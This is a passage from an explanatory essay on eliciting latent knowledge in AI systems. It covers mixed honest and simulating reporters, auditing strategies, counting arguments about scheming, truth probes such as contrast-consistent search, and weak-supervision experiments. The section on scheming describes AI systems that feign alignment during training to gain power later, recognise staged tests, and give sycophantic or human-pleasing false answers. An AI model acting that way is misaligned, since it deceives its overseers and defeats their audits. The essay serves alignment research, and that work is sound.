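The modes argument depends on a particular kind of predictor, but the Alignment Research Center also expects mixtures in a more ordinary case. In the compression proposal, the ideal code would record only a person's beliefs, but a real compressor would probably have to approximate it. The center expects the best practical compressor to do something like translation in some places and something more like imitation in others.

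In a discussion of the 2021 report, a reader questioned whether a bad reporter could fake consistency with a model of intermediate size. Such a model might understand a known memory attack but not a much more exotic one, and the reporter would then fail the consistency checks on plans that used the exotic attack. The reply was that a rough guess at people's errors should remove most of the suspicious correlations, and that the reporter could make up for the remaining failures by being faster and simpler.

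The reader then proposed a reporter that translates on hard questions and uses the intermediate model only where it is confident that this model understands everything relevant. That reporter would need a cheap way to tell hard questions from easy ones. It would also need to look at other scenes to find out which correlations to fake, and some of those would be hard. If one scene in a thousand is hard and it samples 1,000 scenes, the chance that it meets at least one is

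$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%,$$

so it would often have to translate anyway.

The reader also suggested that if the smaller, intermediate model represents the scene accurately, the reporter can more simply translate from that model, without faking anything. It would then translate from the large predictor on hard questions and from the intermediate model on easy ones, which the reader thought would be "an ok reporter to get." So a mixture can be harmless if the part that doesn't read the predictor gets its answers from another accurate model, but not if it gets them from people's mistaken beliefs.

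### Learning the shortcuts and then removing them

Christiano and colleagues hope to turn some mixed reporters, such as the one that answers too early, into honest reporters by removing the shortcut and keeping the translator.

This would be fairly easy if the builders knew the shortcut. Call it $H$. They would search for a component $D$ that makes the combination score well:

$$\min_D \big[\text{loss}(D + H) + \text{penalty}(D + H)\big].$$

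If the best-scoring reporter consists of a translator and this shortcut, the search should return the translator as $D$. The builders would then discard $H$ and use $D$ alone. $D$ would be slower, but it would answer only after determining whether the robber takes the diamond.

The useful shortcuts probably depend on the predictor, the training scenes and what people believe, so the builders won't usually know them in advance. The builders would have to search for the shortcuts with imitative generalization, so that people could tell them from the translator.

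For this to work, imitative generalization has to be at least as good as gradient descent at finding tricks that score well. Christiano and colleagues find that plausible, since people's existing knowledge should help the search. But the tricks also have to be in a form that people can use, which may be less efficient than building them directly into a network.

Removing shortcuts doesn't help with the mixed reporter in the table, because that reporter never learned to translate from cells. If the builders took out its simulator, it would have no answers for the new mode.

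### Auditing a mixed reporter

Auditors could test a reporter by staging scenes that would fool an ordinary viewer, then asking questions they already know the answers to. A simulator of that viewer would fail these tests. But if the tests are only about where objects are, the reporter from the chair example passes all of them and still gives wrong answers about whether an object is the original.

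If a reporter simulates people on 1% of questions, a random sample of 200 questions has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But auditors can't draw such a sample, because they can only score questions whose answers they can find out. Their success rate on those questions is weak evidence of how the reporter handles a mode of prediction that the staged scenes never involve. The vault's search for plans could also favor those that exploit whatever the reporter fails to translate, since they would look safe.

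A reporter that translates for some variables and simulates people for others may contradict itself. For example, it might translate when asked whether anyone carried a chair out at 7:05 and say yes, but simulate when asked about the chair by the table and say it has been there all along. Auditors could look for such conflicts by asking several questions about one event. This is less likely to work if the reporter switches between translating and simulating according to the predictor's mode, because it may then simulate people on every question about the event and give consistent but false answers.

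Several reporters with different gaps would also help, if the owner took a report of tampering from any one of them seriously. But they might all share a gap. If translating from cells takes a lot of computation, every reporter trained on that predictor is under the same training pressure to avoid it.

### Many interpretations that fit the labels

There are many more than two possible reporters, because a reporter can translate on some kinds of question and simulate on others. With 20 kinds of question, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and all of them match correct labels on scenes that fool nobody.

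A lemma by Friedl and colleagues extends their theorem about perfect feedback to reporters that partly translate and partly simulate. Under the same indifference condition, the agent could learn any goal that rewards the same behavior in training but leads to very bad results by the intended standard in at least one other situation. That goal could be "tell the truth about positions, and say what the evaluator thinks about identity." One situation in which thieves replace everything with copies is enough for the lemma to apply. Neither the lemma nor the theorem shows how likely the bad outcome is.

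One critic of the 2021 report argues that the real difficulty is agreement about what words refer to, which Friedl and colleagues assume. In the critic's terms, drawn from logic, the labels are sentences, and the reporter must match their words to parts of the predictor so that the sentences come out true. Many ways of matching may do this, including some that connect "diamond" with the predictor's representation of something else.

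Suppose the predictor's state consists of 20 on-off values, and people label 10,000 different states "diamond present" or "diamond absent." There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states, so the number of rules that agree with all the labels is

$$2^{\,1{,}048{,}576 - 10{,}000} = 2^{\,1{,}038{,}576}.$$

Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists that a simplicity penalty would eliminate. More labels would also expose many accidental matches. The objection is serious only if some wrong interpretations are short and keep fitting as the labels accumulate.

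The critic suggests one that might. A reporter could work out what a person would say, then invent an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. Logicians can do something similar, because by Gödel's completeness theorem any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. This reporter would give the same answers as a human simulator, but it could also pass a test that required it to justify each answer by pointing to activations in the predictor, so passing wouldn't prove that it was translating.

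The critic tentatively proposes training the reporter on the judgments of people who study the insides of neural networks, and following each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears in training. The reporter would still copy those experts' systematic mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also warn that if a concept is complicated enough, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for. They expect researchers to choose between interpretations by checking whether the interpretations of different parts agree, and by judging which one is least likely to have invented the concept. If anyone could define those checks fully, the builders could use them as a training penalty.

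## The similar argument about scheming AI

Different motives can produce the same good behavior, just as different reporters can fit the same labels. An AI that performs well in training may have the goal its builders intended, or it may be *scheming*, behaving well to gain the freedom to pursue other goals later. Both can get the same training score, so researchers again have to ask which one the inductive bias favors.

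In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets three conditions for scheming. The AI must understand that it is in training, care about things beyond the *episode* (the stretch of activity over which training scores it), and seek a high score as a way to get power later for itself or other AIs. He estimates about a 25% chance of this if developers use ordinary methods to train an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, has goals, and understands its situation.

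| | The vault's reporter | An AI with goals |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted model | Translates the predictor's beliefs | Pursues the intended goal |
| Unwanted model | Predicts what a person would conclude | Pursues another goal and plays along for now |
| During training | Both answer every labeled question correctly | Both do every task well |
| When they differ | When a scene would fool people | When the schemer sees a good opportunity |

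In 2021 Christiano called his instrumental policy "closely related to deceptive alignment," which is another name for scheming. He added that he was often thinking of models "intrinsically motivated" to game the loss, not models that game it to gain influence. Christiano and colleagues describe the human simulator as a "myopic" way of "playing the training game," because it treats each question separately. They expect techniques for getting honest reports to help against scheming too, since both problems require a regularizer that prefers an honest policy to another policy with the same loss.

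In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the 2021 report. A child inherits a company and has to choose someone to run it. The candidates are saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want the child to think things are going well, and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The human simulator is closest to a sycophant. As an example of dishonesty without scheming, Hubinger describes a language model that repeats a mistake it has seen programmers make many times, even though it in some sense knows the correct code. He is more worried about schemers, and his best guess is that training will produce them by default.

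### A short goal and a short pointer

Hubinger simplifies an AI into a model of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. Any capable AI needs the first two, so only the goal makes one AI's description longer than another's. An AI that contains the intended goal has to specify it in full. Another AI could contain a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever this person wants," but the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every training situation. A schemer's goal can be as short as "gold coins," because the schemer can work out while it runs that the best way to get coins later is to do what its trainers want now. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the schemer's goal stays short, so scheming should eventually have the shortest description.

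The argument about reporters has the same form. The human simulator's description can only get so long, while the direct translator's may keep growing. But the schemer gains an advantage when people want something complicated, whereas the vault's owner wants to know something simple. The translator's description grows because the predictor's concepts are so unlike hers.

Carlsmith doubts that a schemer would need many fewer parameters. To do well in training, every candidate model has to understand the intended goal, so its world model already contains that concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the total, and pointing to one should take far fewer. With so many possible goals, a schemer might have one that is even easier to point to, but Carlsmith thinks the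 difference could be tiny compared with the model's capacity.

This reply helps the translator only if the predictor already represents the diamond. If the predictor represents only atoms, the reporter needs its own definition of a diamond. And if the predictor models people, the human simulator can easily point to that model. So although pointers reduce the schemer's advantage, they may increase the human simulator's.

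Carlsmith also suggests why training might favor simplicity. A model that uses fewer parameters for one job can use the rest to score higher. This wouldn't favor either of two separate reporters that already answer every training question correctly. It could matter if the reporter shared parameters with the predictor, which could use the spare ones to improve its forecasts.

### The cost of reasoning about training

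The schemer's short goal makes it slower, because it has to reason from "I want gold coins" to "I should do what my trainers want," and may also have to check whether it could safely stop cooperating. An AI with the intended goal skips these steps. Hubinger thinks schemers do worse than other models on speed, and Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Carlsmith suggests that builders could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real chances to escape harder to tell from traps.

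Like a schemer, the human simulator does work that its alternative doesn't, but while a speed penalty works against schemers, it could favor either reporter. A schemer does the whole task and also reasons about its training, so it should be slower than an AI that simply has the intended goal. The difference may be small. If the task takes $10^9$ operations and the extra reasoning takes $10^6$, scheming adds only 0.1%. The human simulator does inference instead of translating, and either can take longer.

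Hubinger doubts that builders could strongly favor fast computation without hurting a model's performance. He points to an experiment with language models of different sizes on a translation task, where the smallest models that fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He concludes that real-world data follow rules that are simple rather than fast to compute. But a smaller network has fewer parameters and also does less computation, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of speed alone.

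He also considers a penalty on the average time per input instead of the maximum. This would discourage scheming on easy inputs, where a short calculation gives the answer. But scheming might still be the easiest way to do well on inputs that require long reasoning anyway. The AI could then scheme on only some inputs, much as a mixed reporter simulates people on only some questions.

### Whether there are more bad models than good ones

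A *counting argument* has this form: a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives this form, with the goals of a superintelligent AI as an example.

Carlsmith applies the counting argument to an AI that earns its score by collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming has to care about the coins, the score, or something that nearly always goes with them. A schemer could care about paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training. Similarly, the questions people can't check have one set of honest answers and a great many sets of dishonest ones.

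Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are $10^8$ pairs of numbers below 10,000, and each pair could have any of 19,999 sums as its answer. In the experiment they cite, a network learned from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all of these is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}.$$

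Only one in 19,999 of these functions gives the right answer to any given new problem. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost always be wrong on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

The space also contains bad networks. Another group trained networks to fit their training data and *fail* on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on new data, where guessing gets 50%. Ordinary training avoided all of these bad networks, even though many had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% right.

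### Why a count needs a measure

Counting functions assumes that training is equally likely to produce each of them. To do without that assumption, we need a *measure*, which gives each function $f$ a weight $\mu(f)$. The probability of a dishonest reporter, given that the reporter fits the labels, is then

$$P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{fits}) = \frac{\sum_{\text{dishonest } f \text{ that fit}} \mu(f)}{\sum_{\text{all } f \text{ that fit}} \mu(f)}.$$

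For example, suppose eight on-off switches determine how a reporter behaves, so there are 256 settings. Only 21 functions fit the labels, one honest and 20 dishonest. The honest function needs three switches in particular positions, and the other five can be in any position, so $2^5 = 32$ settings produce it. Each dishonest function needs all eight switches in particular positions, so only one setting produces it.

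| What we count | Honest | Dishonest | Share that is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Settings, if honesty needs three switches | 32 | 20 | 38% |
| Settings, if honesty needs five switches | 8 | 20 | 71% |

The number of dishonest functions is the same in every row, but the share ranges from 38% to 95%. Counting settings gives more weight to functions that need fewer switches, so the counting argument becomes a simplicity argument. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay called the two arguments "two sides of the same coin." If so, the large number of bad functions gives no reason to expect one beyond the simplicity argument.

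Counting parameter settings is only a rough guide, because gradient descent may reach some settings more easily than others. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues that compares gradient descent with drawing parameter settings at random until a network performs well. The two methods had fairly similar chances of producing a given model, which makes a random draw of settings a more realistic picture of training than a random draw of functions.

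The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could count "simulate the labeler" as one function, or count a separate function for each of a hundred imaginary viewers who would all give the same answers in training. The second way gives a hundred times as many simulators without making training any more likely to produce one. Carlsmith acknowledges that goals have this problem. The space of possible goals seems infinite, so he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure.

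### How much the objection settles

Carlsmith doesn't rely on a strict count either. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Training might likewise favor one class of models. Carlsmith notes that even if there were $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer, a step of gradient descent might rule out half the candidates. A hundred extra steps could then cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

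But those steps can favor one model over another only if the two differ in a way that affects training. A schemer's extra reasoning might be such a difference if it hurts performance. If the translator and the human simulator have the same loss, more steps won't favor the translator unless something else in the training does.

Carlsmith gives more weight to the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid it. He admits this isn't a principled argument. Belrose and Pope answer that people could have made the same argument about networks failing on new data, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One reply is that researchers learned to prevent those failures only after running into them, and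 don't yet have that experience with scheming.

The success at addition is good evidence that training prefers a regular rule to an arbitrary list of answers, but not that it prefers translation to simulation, since both are regular rules. The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay includes a closer comparison. Researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge, so the AI learned to go right. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed this. That is encouraging, because the AI didn't learn a strange rule that merely fit the new examples. The vault's builders can't easily do the same, because they can't label the scenes that fool people.

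Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a definite inner goal. They discuss a frog that snaps at flies. Most small black dots around it are flies, so its behavior doesn't show whether it is after flies or dots. They argue that there is no further fact to discover, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This may be a good answer to some worries about hidden goals. But whether a reporter translates or simulates affects its answers when the video is fake, and the vault's search may often find such cases.

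Another of their arguments is that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behavior completely in response to subtle signs that it could escape, but the human simulator doesn't have to do this. The bias might even make the translator less likely to be learned, if only a small change in the predictor's state distinguishes a real video from a fake.

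### Errors without a motive

Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are estimates of how likely scheming is. They don't apply to a human simulator, which needs no goal, plan or awareness of its training. A person could think scheming almost impossible and still expect a reporter to say whatever people would believe.

Schemers also seem numerous because many different goals, such as making paperclips or making staples, can lead a schemer to the same good behavior when it reasons about how to achieve them. This doesn't apply to the simulator, which predicts what a viewer would say and has no separate goal that could vary.

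Schemers and human simulators also fail at different times. A schemer that knows about a faked video may report it truthfully for years, until it sees a good chance to gain from lying. A human simulator gives the wrong answer the first time a scene would fool the person it simulates, even if nobody benefits. Staged scenes can therefore expose a human simulator, but a schemer may recognize the test and answer correctly.

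Auditors could also offer an AI a fake opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to expose some early schemers but warns that training them on the result might only make them more cautious. Training a human simulator on a staged scene may instead teach it to simulate a better-informed viewer.

Builders may have a chance to prevent scheming early in training, but they may not have the same chance with simulation. Before an AI understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide an unwanted goal, so Carlsmith expects training to penalize the goal whenever it lowers the score. A simulator can answer the training questions correctly without understanding that it is in training, so training may never penalize it.

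A reporter could still have some of a schemer's abilities. Christiano and colleagues consider a powerful model that reasons about how to get a low loss. It would probably know whether a question could appear in training, and they think it might answer very badly if the question couldn't appear there. Unlike a simple human simulator, such a model would be aware of its training, but it wouldn't have to want power.

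## Models trained on human text

The vault's predictor forecasts video, so it might not contain a good model of people. A large language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train it to answer questions, usually with the same network serving as both predictor and reporter. Pretraining might therefore bias the reporter before anyone has labeled an answer, but researchers disagree about in which direction.

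### The case for simulation

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer would put next, whether or not it's true. By the time developers collect labels, the model already contains most of what a human simulator needs, and training needs little information to select it.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a question about what happens if you break a mirror. An early language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. If then asked whether this is true, the advanced model might well reply that it's only a superstition. Asking for the truth in the first place may not help, because people mostly say "tell me the truth" when they expect a lie, so the phrase could even make a false continuation more likely.

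If developers mark superstitious answers wrong and sensible answers right, a model might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to give whatever answer would get the most votes on a question-and-answer site. Collin Burns, who later led OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors, guessed in 2022 that the language models of the time represented roughly what a person would call true and had no separate representation of their own beliefs.

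### The case for translation

Predicting text may also require tracking which claims are true. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out how much this helps in a toy world. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise random answers replace both. Tracking whether the first is correct lets a model be confident about the second in correct examples and spread its bets in the rest. If there are very many possible answers, this saves

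$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per example. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers trained on such data first memorized the facts, then gradually came to represent true and false examples so differently that a linear boundary could separate them.

In real text the effect may be much weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues checked news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of these events were false, and if one event in an article was false, the chance that another was false rose to about 4%. Using this correlation would save a model less than a thousandth of a bit per pair of events, though the savings could add up over a long article, and other kinds of text may mix truth and falsehood more unevenly. In the toy world, "truth" also means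 only the answer that appears most often with a given subject, so if most writers shared a mistake, the model would represent the mistake as true.

Language models have two other advantages over the vault's predictor. A language model learns largely from human writing, so it probably has a concept of a diamond much like ours. The argument that translation could take more bits than simulation depended on a predictor with concepts foreign to people. A language model also already produces words, so a translator doesn't have to learn the language of the answers.

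These advantages may shrink once a model works out things that nobody has written down. Burns worried that such knowledge might have no connection to language, like the concepts of MuZero, a system that learned to play board games without reading about them. He still thought it about 75–80% likely that future models would represent the truth of a statement in a usable form, counting cases where this took some changes to prompts or training. One respondent thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to hold for at least some time past human level, but added that the real issue is whether reporting the truth is simpler than giving whatever answer minimizes the loss.

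### When the training text contradicts itself

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model that reads correct and wrong answers equally often comes to prefer the correct ones. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. He added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

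When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, the share was 49%. In larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, the share was about 55% when the model couldn't learn which wrong answer the text would contain, and about 43% when it could.

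One false rule of a different kind was an exception, with the correct solution at about 56%, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why. His experiments also failed to confirm his original idea that models prefer truth because it takes fewer bits to store. The results still count against the hope that prediction alone filters out human error, because superstitions and shared misconceptions are more like a consistent false rule than like random mistakes. But the experiment measured only which solution the models predicted, and a model that predicts two answers equally often might still represent which one is true.

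### A probe that needs no labels

Reading a belief directly from a model's activations would avoid relying on human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding beliefs by searching the activations for logical consistency. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a feature that represents truth should give them opposite values.

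Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No." It records the activations for each version and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself doesn't stand out. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call these $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

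$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since a probe that always answered 50% would otherwise be perfectly consistent. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a pair of 0.5s gives 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. The probe is trained without labels for which statements are true. Training also doesn't determine which of its two outputs means "true," so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

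Over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented correct answers that it did not output, but correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so its accuracy may have fallen only because the prompt was unusual.

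The test questions were also ones people can answer, so the probe could have reached high accuracy by tracking either the truth or what an informed person would say.

### The argument from few candidates

Burns knew that the probe might find what a person would say instead of what the model believes, since a person's opinions are also consistent. He argued that this needn't matter much. A model may regularly represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so is of little use unless the text is about him. If there are only a few such features, researchers could list them all and pick the right one, which takes one bit of information for two features and only ten bits for 1,024.

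He proposed getting the last bit from questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On those, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, because people don't know the answers, and the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%. This wouldn't work directly on the vault's faked video, because the owner is confident that the diamond is safe. But researchers could identify the right feature using unsolved problems in science and then read the same feature when the vault's video might be fake. This works only if the model uses the same feature for truth in both settings.

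Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, rejected the premise that few features would pass. They proved that for any way of dividing questions into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe has a loss of zero. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

One of the two probabilities is always 1 and the other is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such division, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

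In the first experiment, each prompt about a movie review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. In the second, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, although the prompt never stated her opinion on the question being tested.

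Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the second experiment might not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. It might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Their broader objection doesn't depend on which it detected. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and many famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent.

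The number of candidates may matter less than how hard they are to tell apart. Labels on easy questions would quickly rule out "Banana" and most individual opinions, but not the opinion of a well-informed person.

### What followed

Later researchers tried to make the probe less sensitive to irrelevant features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Prominent features other than truth were still one of the challenges in the 2026 tests by Anthropic's fellows.

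Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain many truth-like features that differ in how widely they apply. They trained linear probes with labels on five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. But these probes did little better than guessing at detecting *sycophantic* lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They scored about 0.55, and guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so a general feature does exist. After removing the most general features from the activations, the researchers still found others that worked only for a single kind.

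This makes it harder to identify a feature on unsolved scientific problems and then trust it in the vault. The feature might apply only to science, or combine a general feature with a narrow one. Training on every kind of question would help, but it would require correct labels for each.

Training a language model to be an assistant may make things worse. In one large model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it.

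### Truthfulness as a learned character

A language model can imitate many different writers, some of whom may be truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that pretraining leads a model to group truthful writers into a *persona* because these writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model infers from a prompt which persona is likely to be writing and answers accordingly.

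After a model called Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions, the share of its answers to unrelated questions that human raters judged truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives no information about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts. On a second set of 83 questions, training on truthful answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

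Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial world in which simulated writers do arithmetic. Each operator has a true and a false meaning, and for each operator a writer mostly uses one or the other. When the training data contained a group of writers who were truthful about every operator, the model predicted truthful answers on a fourth operator for a new writer who had been truthful about three. When each writer in the training data was truthful about different operators, the model predicted false answers for the new writer. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer it was imitating, which suggests that it computed both and then selected one.

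If large models work this way, developers who train for honesty are mostly changing which answer the model chooses, which should be easy. But the truthful persona is a model of writers. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so a reporter that always adopts this persona would simulate those experts. It would correctly deny that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, but it would say the diamond is safe if the video would fool an expert. Under their hypothesis, a model also couldn't extend truthfulness to subjects on which it has never seen true statements.

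Burns was more hopeful. If a prompt contained correct answers to several questions that no human could answer, he expected a good enough model to continue with more correct answers, if it knew them. The model would have to imagine a writer more knowledgeable than any in its training data, and the easiest way might be to give that writer its own beliefs. The writer would then give the same answers as a direct translator. Nobody can write that prompt without already having the answers, but a developer might suggest such a writer in other ways.

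Role-play makes it harder to tell what a probe has found. Ying and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then counted true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that tracked only the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored near 0.5, so they tracked neither reliably. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines failures on role-play, adds training examples in which the user demands the opposite of the correct answer, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting whether the model followed instructions.

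### Separating "someone says X" from "X is true"

A more radical approach is to change the training text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. They care more about whether a statement is true than whether someone would say it, and they point out that a sentence in the training data isn't true just because somebody wrote it.

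Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how training data could separate what is true from what people say. Their system would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what, and when. Only direct measurements, proved statements and the results of computations would appear as plain facts. Whenever the model explained why a source claimed X, it would have to consider "X is true" as a possible cause and give it a probability. Users would then ask about X itself rather than what somebody would say about it.

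A small example shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose X has a 50% chance of being true, and each source would claim it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. If two independent sources claim X, its probability becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = 0.9,$$

and the chance that a third source will also claim it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Now suppose all three sources watched the same faked video and would say that the diamond was safe in any case. Their claims are then no evidence at all. The probability that the diamond is safe stays at 50%, while the chance that the third source will say so is 100%.

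This design partly avoids the problem of people having to decide what to tag as "truth." A scale under the pedestal could supply a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and having to explain claims from many sources would give the model some training on the truth of everything else.

The model might still come to use "X is true" for something else that explains the claims, such as "informed people agree on X." Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions, which they say need testing: that real facts will usually provide shorter explanations that cover more sources, and that the distinction will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no finished algorithm. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model might have beliefs that it can't put into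 words.

### Questions that would tell the two apart

A test has to use facts that the model knows, and the right questions depend on whom the model might be simulating.

| Kind of question | Direct translator | Simulator of a typical writer | Simulator of the best experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people believe a myth, but experts know better | Right | Often wrong | Right |
| Experts know that they don't know | Right | A guess | Unsure |
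| Experts are confident and wrong | Right | Usually wrong | Wrong |

Tests about common misconceptions use the first kind of question. They can expose a simulator of typical writers, but they can't distinguish a translator from a simulator of experts. Burns's proposal uses the second kind. A confident, correct answer to such a question would be good evidence that the model isn't simulating existing experts, though it might be simulating an imaginary expert who knows more. The third kind is closest to the faked video.

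Researchers could create questions of the third kind by training a model only on text from before an expert consensus was overturned, together with the measurements that overturned it. They would label questions with the answers experts of that time would have given, leave out the disputed subject, and then ask about it. A wrong answer might only mean that the model had never worked out the truth, so the researchers would first need to show that it predicted new measurements better than the old consensus did. If it did, and still gave the experts' answer, it would be simulating them.

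## Experiments with flawed supervisors

To distinguish honest reporting from imitation, an experiment must include questions that the supervisor gets wrong but the researchers can answer. Researchers usually create these by taking tasks with known answers and deliberately weakening the supervision, for example by hiding the labels, taking them from a weaker model, or adding mistakes. They then score the trained model against the true answers, which the vault's owner cannot do.

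### Doing without labels on hard questions

One way to avoid teaching a model people's mistakes is to never show it human labels on hard questions. *Unsupervised elicitation*, which includes consistency-based probes, uses no labels. *Easy-to-hard generalization* uses correct labels on easy questions and relies on the model to generalize to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both under conditions that earlier experiments had mostly left out.

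The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), starts with unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier one, and a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that has only been pretrained. It uses the true answers to the hard task to score the methods and to work out the best score a method could achieve. Some methods use prompts. In *bootstrapping*, for instance, the model labels the examples, and its labels go into the prompt for the next round. Other methods are linear probes, including one trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

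The first challenge is a feature more noticeable than truth. Canavan and colleagues asked for the better of two solutions to a grade-school math problem, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense.

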